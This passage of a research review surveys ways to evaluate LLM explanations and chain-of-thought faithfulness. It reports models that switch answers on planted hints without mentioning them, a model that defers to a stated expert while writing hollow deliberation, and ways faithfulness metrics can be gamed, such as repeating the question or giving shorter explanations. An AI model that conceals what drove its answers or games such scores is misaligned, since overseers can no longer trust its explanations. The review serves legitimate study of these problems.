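In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024), Dalal, Valentino and colleagues introduced IBE-Eval, to their knowledge the first method to score model explanations automatically by criteria from the philosophy of science. It uses several separate calculations instead of a judge's overall impression. Each question describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. A model explains each option in a series of if-then steps, and IBE-Eval has to pick the explanation that supports the right option.

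Suppose a plant has wilted, and the options are that nobody watered it or that its label fell off. The explanation for the first option might be that an unwatered plant's soil dries out, which makes the plant wilt. The explanation for the second might be that if the label falls off, the owner forgets the species and might use the wrong fertilizer, which might make the plant wilt.

Consistency is whether the premise p and the explanation E together entail the conclusion c:

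p ∪ E ⊨ c

To check this, GPT-3.5 translates the steps into the programming language Prolog, and a solver searches for a proof. Both explanations of the wilted plant pass.

Parsimony has two measures. Proof depth is the number of rules that the solver uses, which is two for the watering explanation and three for the label. Concept drift is the number of new nouns that the explanation brings in:

drift = |nouns in E − (nouns in p ∪ nouns in c)|

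The watering explanation adds only "soil", so its drift is 1. The label explanation adds "owner", "species" and "fertilizer", so its drift is 3.

For coherence, a small language model scores how strongly the "if" part of each step supports the "then" part, and IBE-Eval averages these scores. For uncertainty, another small model rates how certain the wording is, and IBE-Eval adds up the ratings for the explanation's assumptions and its summary. The word "might" counts against the label explanation. A linear regression, fitted on a small set of examples, combines all the measures into one score.

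Dalal and colleagues tried this on two sets of questions with explanations from three models, which gives six results for each method.

| Method | Right option chosen |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Consistency alone | 51–55% |
| Proof depth alone | 53–67% |
| Concept drift alone | 57–67% |
| Coherence alone | 56–66% |
| Uncertainty alone | 56–70% |
| All of them (IBE-Eval) | 70–77% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 43–63% |
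| Human readers | 90–100% |

IBE-Eval clearly beat the GPT-3.5 judge and agreed more closely with human preferences. The GPT-3.5 judge did little better than guessing, but GPT-3.5 is now a very old model. People, in this case the paper's own authors, did far better than either.

Consistency was almost useless for identifying the right option because the models built valid arguments for wrong options about as often as for right ones. Uncertainty was the best predictor in the regression analysis, but hedging isn't really a fault in an explanation. A model probably hedges when arguing for an option it already considers unlikely. If so, IBE-Eval partly measures how likely the model considers the answer rather than how good the explanation is.

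IBE-Eval's stated target is plausibility, and nothing in the experiment could show faithfulness. The prompt required the models to write an explanation for each option, so at least one explanation in each pair defended an answer the model hadn't chosen and therefore couldn't describe a decision the model had made.

IBE-Eval also comes close to testing whether each part of an explanation is necessary to it, but doesn't. Proof depth counts only the rules the solver uses, so an unused rule doesn't affect it. But once the explanation is in Prolog, a grader could delete one rule at a time and check whether the solver can still prove the conclusion. This would be a simple version of Strevens's deletion procedure, although it wouldn't distinguish a causal derivation from an invented one. Dalal and colleagues mention hardness to variation as a further criterion, but say it might not be straightforward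 to implement.

### A rubric from the classroom

*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric for explanations of any kind, which separates what an explanation contains from how good it is. By content, an explanation is a commentary if it states a choice and gives a reason for it, a justification if it also gives evidence, and an argument if it then adds emotional appeals or qualifiers, which usually mean that the writer wants to persuade.

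The rater answers a series of yes-or-no questions. If the choice or the reason is missing, the text isn't an explanation. If both are there, the rater checks whether the commentary is grammatical, well worded, cohesive, concise, appropriate and coherent. If the answer to any of these is "no", the rater marks the commentary as bad and stops. Otherwise the rater looks for evidence and asks whether it is plausible, then looks for signs of an argument and asks whether the writer's stance is clear.

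Galvan-Sosa and colleagues collected about 26,000 explanations that seven people and six language models gave for their answers to multiple-choice questions on common sense, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay grading. Two human experts and GPT-4o marked 920 of the explanations, and GPT-4o alone marked another 4,140. The two experts agreed well, scoring 0.86 for explanation type on a measure the researchers designed for nested categories.

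The raters found few bad explanations, and most of those were commentaries. Wordiness was the fault in about 97% of the bad commentaries by open models and 99% of those by closed models. Poor word choice and bad grammar were rare. People's bad explanations were more often incoherent.

Of the faults in this rubric, wordiness is the closest to having unnecessary parts, and readers can evidently recognise it. But penalising it can favour the less specific explanation. In one question about fallacies, someone mentions starving children to get Luke to eat sheep's brains. The explanation that raters considered good says the reason is subjective and has nothing to do with Luke's tastes or any benefit to him. The one they considered bad says the speaker is making Luke feel guilty, which is an appeal to emotion, but it also repeats the details of the meal.

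The complaint is fair because the menu is padding. But the second explanation identifies the fallacy, while the first would fit almost any irrelevant reason for eating something. The better diagnosis gets no credit because the rubric has no question about specificity and marking stops at the first fault.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left fidelity, their word for faithfulness, out of their rubric because it concerns the internal workings of AI models and they wanted one that applied to explanations in general.

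### Planted errors and missing steps

A reader has to follow an argument to say which steps it needs. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested whether LLM judges can do this, using 450 mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step as correct and useful. Mittal and Arike damaged these solutions in two ways, so they knew what the judges should find.

Mittal and Arike first had a language model rewrite one step in the middle of a solution so that it still looked reasonable but no longer followed. "5! = 120" might become "4! = 24", which is true but isn't what the solution needs. This tests a logical property, although they call it a test of causality. They didn't measure whether the model that wrote the solution had used the original step.

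Mittal and Arike showed three judges either the suspect step and everything before it, or the whole solution without saying where the error was. They also gave the judges undamaged solutions to count false alarms.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step: error detected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| One step: false alarms | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: error detected | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
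| Whole solution: exact step found | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: false alarms | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

The judges did well when they checked one step at a time, but much worse when they had to search a whole solution for an error. If half the solutions contained an error, about 90% of o4-mini's warnings about single steps would be right, compared with 70% of its warnings about whole solutions. When the judges picked the wrong step, they tended to pick one that came too early, perhaps because they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious. They also missed more errors in steps written mostly in words than in steps full of symbols, so they may do poorly on explanations of loan decisions or diagnoses, which are mostly words.

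For the second kind of damage, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 4. The heaviest deletion removes six steps from a solution of median length, which is 13 steps. The judges still gave the shortened solutions average scores of 2.9 to 3.3, compared with a reference score of 2.17. Even the best judges' scores correlated with the reference at only 0.33.

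The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, not from human graders. GPT-4.1 had the original solution and the deleted steps, so the scores show how one judge grades when it is given what is missing. They are still good evidence that judges overlook gaps. One likely reason is that a model that can solve the problem fills in the missing steps as it reads, as a good mathematician might.

Necessity is hard to grade because it depends on what the reader already knows. A judge that can derive the answer from the question may mark every step as unnecessary, even though a schoolchild might need all of them. To get a stable grade, someone has to tell the judge what knowledge it may assume.

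The judges in this experiment are well behind the best current models, and each task used only one prompt. Newer judges may well make fewer mistakes, but better reading might not help with a question that the text doesn't answer.

### Two similar self-checks

Du and colleagues give an example of such a question from a model's long attempt at a competition geometry problem. Two sentences in the attempt look like ordinary self-checks. In the first, the model writes that it may have "made an error in the problem setup" and will check again. In the second, which comes later, it writes that its error may be in the coordinates of point A. The first sentence made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

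They call this change the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. Let V(s) be the probability that the model reaches its eventual answer if it continues from the text s. The advantage of adding a step a is

A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s)

They estimated each V by having the model finish the solution 50 times from that point and counting how often it reached the same answer. The sentence resampling in *Thought Anchors* is similar, but advantage also shows whether a step moved the model towards its answer or away from it.

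With fifty attempts and a true chance of about half, the standard error is 7 percentage points for each V and 10 for the difference between two. A chain with hundreds of steps would therefore contain many large differences by luck alone. Du and colleagues instead looked for lasting changes in level, and called a step consequential only if there was at least a 95% probability that it had shifted the chance by more than 10 points. When they chose steps using half of the attempts and checked them with the other half, 97–99% were confirmed, compared with 10–36% of steps chosen by comparing neighbouring steps.

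Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of all steps in the responses of a small Qwen model without its thinking mode. In correct responses, expressions of doubt and self-checks were the most likely to be consequential. In incorrect responses, the statement of the final answer was the most likely, which suggests that the model often made up an answer at the end.

A further experiment shows that a model can write out a long deliberation in which no step is consequential. Du and colleagues had the Qwen model, now in thinking mode, read 100 personal disputes and decide whether the author was in the wrong. In 58% of responses, at least one step was consequential. When the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, that share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. It still wrote about 16 steps of deliberation, compared with 19 before.

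### What advantage leaves out

Advantage isn't the same as necessity to the answer. Like resampling, it gives little credit to an indispensable step that the model would almost certainly have written anyway. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, and they prove a formula that shows the connection. If π is the probability that the model writes step a at this point, then the difference between writing a and writing something else is

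A(s, a) / (1 − π)

Suppose the model reaches its answer 90% of the time with a certain step and 40% of the time with any other, and writes that step nine times out of ten. Before the step, its chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. The advantage is only 0.05, which would not count as consequential, but the difference that the step makes is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. (They didn't use this second measure in their experiments, because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps are really the same.)

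This weakens Du and colleagues' conclusion that, in thinking mode, the problems were effectively solved before the response began. They base it on the share of responses in which the model was likely to be right from the first step, which thinking mode raised from 24% to 61%. But a model that reliably works through a calculation also has a high chance of success at the start, even though it may still need to do the calculation.

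### How far judges and critics fall short

Du and colleagues then tested whether a reader could pick out the consequential steps. They used four Qwen models as judges, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and scored each by the area under its precision–recall curve. This is roughly the share of flagged steps that are consequential, averaged as the judge flags more steps. A random ranking would score about 0.02.

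A perfect judge wouldn't score 1, because the labels contain noise. Du and colleagues estimated a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, of about 0.6 by measuring how well half of the attempts could predict labels based on the other half. The best judge scored 0.065 on problems from five of the datasets and 0.080 on a sixth. When the researchers asked the judges for the chance before and after each step and calculated the difference themselves, no judge beat a random ranking.

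They also trained the same four models as critics on many examples of steps with measured values. The results below are for new problems from the five datasets used in that training.

| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critics, overall score | 0.065–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |
| Precision of the critics' top 0.5% of steps | 8–16% | 55–60% |
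| Noise ceiling for the top 0.5% | 72% | 61–62% |

Training helped a lot with incorrect answers, where the critics' most confident choices were nearly as good as the noise allows. Du and colleagues point out that this gain may be partly spurious, since the consequential step in an incorrect response is often the statement of the answer, which is easy to recognise. On correct answers, the critics missed most of what there was to find. Larger critics did hardly any better than small ones.

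Du and colleagues go slightly too far in suggesting that the text of correct solutions contains little usable information about which steps matter. Their own measurements used only the text and the model, which continued from each point in the solution. The judges and critics didn't know how that model would continue. A much stronger critic, or one trained on more than about 120 problems, might learn more about this. But which steps matter depends on the model as well as the text, so a reader with only the text and a general understanding of mathematics lacks some of the information needed to identify them.

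### What people infer

People do no better. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 graduates the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for easy school mathematics problems. Each of 50 questions marked a target sentence and four earlier candidates. Participants had to identify the one candidate whose removal made the model write a different sentence in place of the target.

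Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody got more than 48%. A background in science, experience with AI and extra time on a question made no detectable difference. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%). Participants did better with DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than with Qwen-3 (20.9%).

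One of the questions suggests why the task was so hard. In it, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One candidate restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and another is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The correct answer is the "Hmm" sentence, and without it the model starts a different sentence about what to find first. A sensible reader might choose the restatement instead because it contains the information in the target.

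The restatement logically supports the target, but removing it changes nothing because the question also gives the length of the sprints. This is a simple case of overdetermination. The "Hmm" affects what the model writes next but isn't a reason for anything. Levy and colleagues conclude that people misunderstand how models use their reasoning text, and their results support this. The results don't show that people misunderstand the argument in the text, because following an argument is a different skill. The experiment also measured effects on the next sentence, which can change without affecting the final answer.

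### Importance inside the model

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, compared reading the text with reading the model's internal activity. They removed steps from correct mathematical reasoning one at a time, and made each removal permanent only if the model still reached the right answer in at least four of five attempts and still assigned the remaining text a reasonably high probability. The steps that remained counted as important. A good ranking should leave few steps, because it removes the dispensable ones first.

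The steps were ranked in three ways: by a measure of influence calculated inside the model, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at random. Across five models and two sets of problems, the internal measure left 18% to 31% of the steps. It beat the random order in nine of ten comparisons, though usually by only two to four percentage points. Gemini's ranking did worse than random order in all ten.

A strong judge doing worse than chance is surprising. One possible reason is that the remaining text had to stay probable as well as sufficient. A judge thinking about the mathematics would discard connecting sentences first, which might make the text so disjointed that further removals failed. In that case, Gemini's ranking may have been a reasonable ranking of logical importance.

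Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, even though they read only activity from before the model wrote any later steps. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The labels came from the internal measure of influence, which could have favoured the probes, so the researchers also checked with other labels.

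The comparison isn't quite fair, since the probes were trained on labelled steps and Gemini was not. A small text model trained on the same labels scored between the two, so training explains part of the gap. The probes also worked about as well on the activity of a different model that had only read the reasoning. That model had no access to the first one's internal activity, so the information must be recoverable from the text with the right processing, even though asking for a verdict in words didn't recover it.

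This result is compatible with the poor results of the trained critics. The two groups were looking for different things, and Nikankin and colleagues tested their probes on equal numbers of important and removable steps. High accuracy on such a balanced set doesn't guarantee high precision when the target is rare. If only 2% of steps were important, as with the consequential steps in the other study, a probe that was right 80% of the time on both kinds would wrongly flag about 12 removable steps for each important step it found.

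### What a judge can grade from the page

A judge can still assess an explanation as an argument. The most promising way to test whether the argument needs a step is to remove that step, state what the reader may assume, and ask the judge whether the conclusion still follows. The results from *C2-Faith* favour narrow questions like this over asking a judge to search a long text for faults, although its judges checked whether a step followed rather than whether the argument needed it.

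To test specificity, the grader can give the judge a different case and ask whether the same explanation would fit it equally well. Suppose somebody had told Luke to eat the sheep's brains because everyone else was eating them. The explanation that the reason is subjective and has nothing to do with his tastes would still fit, but the explanation that the speaker is making him feel guilty would not. A judge can see this without knowing about the model that wrote either explanation. *Rubrik's Cube* doesn't include such a question, but one would be easy to add.

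Neither grade measures a step's causal role. The geometry proof doesn't need either of the two self-checks, but the second nearly doubled the model's chance of getting the problem right.

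## Whether the tests agree with one another

A judge's grade for an argument and an experimenter's measurement of what influenced the model can differ without conflicting, because they measure different things. But researchers also describe several tests as tests of faithfulness, and the same explanation often passes one and fails another.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In a planted-hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to an answer the model didn't choose, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." They keep the cases where the model switches to C. The chain of thought counts as faithful if it mentions the professor as an influence, and unfaithful if it argues for C entirely from the facts of the question. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models rarely mention such hints. In 2025 Chen, Benton and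 colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them only 39% of the time.

The great advantage of this test is that the researchers already know one cause of the answer, because they put it there. But somebody still has to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which 12 open models had switched to a hinted answer, and classified the same texts in different ways. A combination of fixed word patterns and a panel of three language models found an acknowledgment in 82.6% of them. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%. (The word patterns alone gave 74.4%, though Young's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%.)

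The gap was widest for hints that appeal to someone's opinion, where the patterns and panel counted 97.3% of chains as faithful and Sonnet counted 53.9%. In 883 of those 2,034 cases, only the patterns and panel counted the chain as faithful, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. A model that writes "the professor thinks it's C, but let me check" and then argues for C has mentioned the hint without admitting that it relied on it. The model rankings also depended on the classifier, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one and seventh under the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8%, both far above the 39% in the earlier study, but that study used different prompts and a different version of the model.

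Sonnet's figures also vary by type of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), which covers the same cases, they range from 35.5% for one type to 79.4% for another, and the hints that went unmentioned weren't consistently the subtle ones.

### Omission and falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the test itself. They argue that a chain of thought that omits the hint is incomplete, as any short text must be, but not necessarily unfaithful.

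They first reproduced the usual result. With three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the chains that led to a hinted answer didn't mention the hint. They then gave those chains two other tests. In one, a chain passes if replacing all of it with three dots changes the answer. In many settings more than 20% passed, and in one setting 60% did. In the other, the unlearning test of Tutek and colleagues, a chain passes if erasing the content of any step from the model changes the answer. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the eligible chains passed. But Gemma did better on the dots test and worse on the unlearning test, and in tests of two larger models the share that passed the dots test ranged from almost none to 72%, depending on the model, the questions and the hint.

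These figures show that the tests disagree, but not that the hint test is wrong. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided case for C, and the model then answers C because of that case. Replacing the case with dots may well change the answer. If it does, the chain passes that test, even though it doesn't tell the reader why the model argued for C.

The unlearning results are weaker evidence. That test covers only cases in which the model would have chosen C after reading the hint even if it had written nothing. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also reports substantial scores on this test from erasing irrelevant knowledge or word-shuffled text.

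Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of the hint's effect that passes through the chain of thought from the part that doesn't. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint, let c and c_h be the chains that the model writes for each, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

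indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The experimenter measures the indirect effect by removing the hint from the question but keeping the chain that the model wrote when the hint was there. With the professor hint, this chain made the hinted answer more probable for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although it never mentioned the professor. So these chains influenced the answer and didn't just justify one the model had already settled on. But a chain that made a persuasive, one-sided case would also have a large indirect effect.

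### Sixteen chances to mention the hint

Zaman and Srivastava also ask whether a model that omits a hint once would mention it if it tried again. Suppose that n of a model's attempts at a question end in the hinted answer, and that c of those mention the hint. The probability that at least one of k attempts, drawn from the n, mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With the professor hint, Gemma's score rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With hints in the form of hidden metadata or black squares next to an answer, the scores of all three hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, and their abstract blames tight limits on length.

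The measure can't support this conclusion by itself. If a model mentions the hint in 10 of 100 chains, faithful@16 is about 0.84, even though nine in ten readers shown a single chain would see one that omits the hint. Drawing more chains doesn't allow any one chain to be longer, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of the length limit.

Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that they are picking out a few lucky attempts. They answer that random mentions would produce similar growth for every type of hint. But with 100 attempts, faithful@16 is 0.84 for ten mentions, 0.16 for one and 0 for none, so different rates of random mention are enough to produce both steep and flat curves. There is a further problem with the language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. More attempts give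 such a judge more chances to report a mention that isn't there. (Zaman and Srivastava did repeat the dots and unlearning tests on chains without any of the hint's words, and their findings held.)

The best defence of hint tests is that the omitted factor stands out from the thousands of other influences on the answer, because adding the professor's opinion changed the answer. A chain with room for several sentences of argument also had room to mention that opinion. Luo and colleagues accept that omitting a hint makes an explanation incomplete, but they count incompleteness as a type of unfaithfulness. That usage is better if faithfulness means accuracy about what led the model to its answer, at least when the missing factor was decisive. Zaman and Srivastava are right, however, that the test doesn't measure the accuracy of anything else in the chain, which could mention the professor and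 still be wrong about all the other reasons.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) avoids much of this dispute by separating completeness from sufficiency and necessity. A chain is complete if it captures everything in the prompt that mattered to the answer. The one-sided case for C could be necessary and sufficient but incomplete. Researchers still often report only one of these properties and call it faithfulness. *CRoS* (2026), for example, uses the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. It sensibly uses open-ended questions, where a model is less likely to give the hinted answer by luck.

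### Testing the tests

To find out which tests to trust, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create some by changing the facts a model works from. They make one copy of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another copy treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer, and "she is a lawyer" is an unfaithful one. A test's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation higher, so scoring at random would give about 0.5.

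They compared seven tests on two models and four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that take several steps. The table gives each test's lowest and highest diagnosticity across the eight combinations of model and task. CC-SHAP has two rows because it works both for explanations written after the answer and for chains of thought.

| Test | What earns a high score | Lowest | Highest |
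|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | Mentioning an inserted word that changed the answer | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simulatability | Helping a predictor | 0.005 | 0.077 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | Explanation and answer depend on the same input words | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | As above | 0.318 | 0.939 |
| Early answering | Cutting the chain short lowers the answer's probability | 0.286 | 0.752 |
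| Filler tokens | Replacing the chain with dots lowers it | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserting an error lowers it | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording leaves the answer's probability unchanged | 0.509 | 0.609 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable test. It beat chance by a statistically significant margin in five of the eight combinations, but on average it picked the faithful explanation only about 55% of the time. No test clearly beat chance on multi-step questions.

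The scores near zero look worse than they are because counterfactual edits and simulatability, as used here, give coarse scores that often tie, and a tie counts as a failure. If ties counted as half, a test that always tied would score 0.5. The same thing happened with the filler test. On one task, Zaman and Srivastava found a diagnosticity of 0.008 with a yes-or-no version and 0.824 when they measured the change in probability. These low scores are a good reason to use graded scores, but they don't mean that simulatability favours unfaithful explanations.

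The extreme results for CC-SHAP are also doubtful because they come from the analogies, where the changes to the models' facts often didn't take hold. In Zaman and Srivastava's check, the models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one less than half the time. The filler test's results are harder to explain by failed changes. Its score of 0.824 was for Qwen on checking facts, where the changes worked well, and it scored 0.280 for Gemma on the same task.

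The results were probably poor partly because several of these tests measure how strongly a text pushes the model towards its answer. "She is a researcher" and "she is a lawyer" both support the answer no, so there is no obvious reason for the true one to have a stronger effect. The benchmark is also limited, since it left out planted hints and unlearning and mostly used explanations that the researchers had constructed. Diagnosticity was generally lower when a model wrote the explanations.

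Direct comparisons also suggest that the tests agree only weakly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares a new test with older ones on one Llama model and reports correlations of about 0.10 with tests that alter the text, 0.25 with unlearning and 0.30 with a measure based on circuits. It presents the low correlations as a sign that the tests complement each other. That may be right, but a test that measured nothing would also correlate weakly with the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, found that training a model to score better on one test that corrupts the chain of thought improved its score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on a second. Unrelated tests should improve together about half the time, so these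 tests have something in common, but not much.

### When exact measurements disagree

Better measurement won't remove every disagreement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations that score the features of an input or pick out the important ones. They show that a criterion of faithfulness for such explanations involves three choices:

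- the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs to try
- the assessment, meaning which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- the aggregation, meaning how to combine the results into one number

If e is the explanation, ν the distribution of comparisons, ℓ the assessment and A the aggregation, then

faithfulness(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], with each comparison ω drawn from ν

Two criteria are "rank-non-equivalent" if they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders for some model and input. Shanklin and colleagues prove with a small example that three well-known criteria are rank-non-equivalent. In the example, a model gives its answer a score of 20 when all four input features are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each assign a contribution to every feature, but differ in which two they rank highest.

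| Features ranked highest | Error in the stated contributions | Score lost by keeping only these two | Score lost by removing these two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The error is the average squared difference between the stated contributions and the four drops above, so lower is better. The next column measures sufficiency, where lower is also better, and the last measures something close to necessity, where higher is better. Each explanation scores best on a different measure. Every number is exact, so a more careful experiment would not change which explanation scores best on each.

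Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is not fully defined until we know what the explanation means. Naming features 2 and 3 might mean that they are enough to produce the answer or that the answer depends on them. They recommend choosing a criterion based on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose, and publishing the choice with the reasons for it.

Their main case is the notice American lenders must send to applicants they refuse, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed dividing the difference between the applicant's risk score and an approved applicant's among the factors, then naming those with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method splits the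 4 equally, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons named. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Changing one factor at a time would fix this case but fail when the outcome is overdetermined, and Shanklin and colleagues sensibly don't offer a universal rule.

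Their diagnosis is less complete for self-explanations. They include only criteria that judge an explanation by how a fixed model responds to altered inputs, so everyone in their comparison already agrees on what kind of evidence matters. People can still disagree about that when judging Claude's story about carrying the 1, and choosing different inputs wouldn't settle whether an explanation has to match Claude's answers or its internal computation.

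### Do altered inputs suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that existing tests, many of which alter the input, aren't suitable for self-explanations at all. According to them, these tests depend on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified:

- two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way
- a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar
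- some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently

Language models cause problems for all three. Their answers vary from run to run and with trivial changes of format, and a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, some models still judge whether a review is positive after an experimenter removes every word that expresses a feeling. Strange inputs can make a model refuse to answer, and asking for an explanation can change the decision.

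These problems are serious. Most can be addressed by repeating the tests and using harmless edits for comparison, but the assumption of independence is harder to fix.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also infer that an explanation is unfaithful if it credits certain words and the prediction stays the same without them. Their own objections undermine this inference, since the remaining words may have been enough to produce the same prediction. They reasonably propose paying more attention to whether explanations help people act well, but they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs tests of faithfulness.

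No single test covers everything, and the useful combinations are those whose blind spots differ.

| Kind of test | Question it answers | Access it needs | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Does the explanation mention a factor that changed the answer? | Prompts and the explanation | Every factor that nobody planted |
| Removing or altering steps | Does the answer depend on the written reasoning? | Control over the model's reasoning text | Steps that back each other up; reactions to unnatural text |
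| Unlearning a step | Does the answer depend on the information in the step? | The model's weights | Side effects of the unlearning |
| Changing named factors | Does the answer depend on what the explanation names? | Prompts and repeated runs | Overdetermination and interacting factors |
| Predicting new answers | Does the explanation help an observer predict the model? | Prompts, new cases and a predictor | False explanations that imply the right answers |
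| Reading by a judge or a person | Does the argument hold together and fit this case? | The text | What happened inside the model |

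## Whether the scores can be gamed

Gaming a score means raising it without improving the quality it is meant to measure. A blind spot in a test does limited harm when researchers only use the test to measure models, but more when developers train or prompt models to score well, because the models can then exploit it.

### A perfect score for repeating the question

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) defines gaming for tests in which an experimenter inserts a word into a question, then records whether the answer changes and whether the model's new explanation mentions the word. In one example, a model reads that an older man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and has to decide whether it follows that the man is outdoors. It first answers that the text doesn't settle this. When the experimenter calls the building "greyish",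 the model switches to yes with 94% probability, and its explanation mentions the sweeping but not the colour.

Let I be 1 if the inserted word changes the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let E be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't. The Counterfactual Test, which Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the share of influential words that the explanations mention:

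CT = P(E = 1 | I = 1)

Siegel and colleagues call a metric α-gameable if some model, given unlimited data, can score at least α even though E and I are statistically independent. When they are independent, knowing whether the explanation mentions a word doesn't help a reader predict whether the word mattered.

By this definition, the Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable, the worst possible result. Suppose an experimenter inserts 1,000 words and 20 of them change the answer. A model that explains every answer by repeating the whole question mentions all 20, so it scores 20/20 = 1. But it also mentions the other 980, so E is always 1 and can't depend on I.

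A similar trick works on tests where a model lists the words that mattered to its answer and the experimenter blanks them out to see whether the answer changes. A model that lists nearly every word will usually pass. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, therefore compare explanations that name the same number of words.

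Siegel and colleagues instead use the correlation between E and I, which they call the phi-CCT. Mentioning every word no longer helps, because a positive score requires explanations to mention influential words more often than other words. The researchers prove that no model's expected score can be above 0 if E and I are independent.

### Short explanations and thorough ones

Correlation has a different weakness. It depends on how rare the influential words are. In one set of questions, only 1.4% of the inserted words changed the answer of a large Qwen model. The invented figures below illustrate this with a model that explains its answers briefly in one condition and thoroughly in the other, where 20 of 1,000 inserted words are influential.

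| | Brief | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Harmless words mentioned | 49 of 980 (5%) | 294 of 980 (30%) |
| phi-CCT | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| phi-CCT if half of the words were influential | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The thorough explanations miss only two of the influential words, but they score lower because they also mention many words that have no influence. If influential words were common, the thorough explanations would score higher. A developer could therefore raise the score just by asking for shorter explanations. The Qwen model scored higher when Siegel and colleagues asked it to be concise than when they asked it to be comprehensive.

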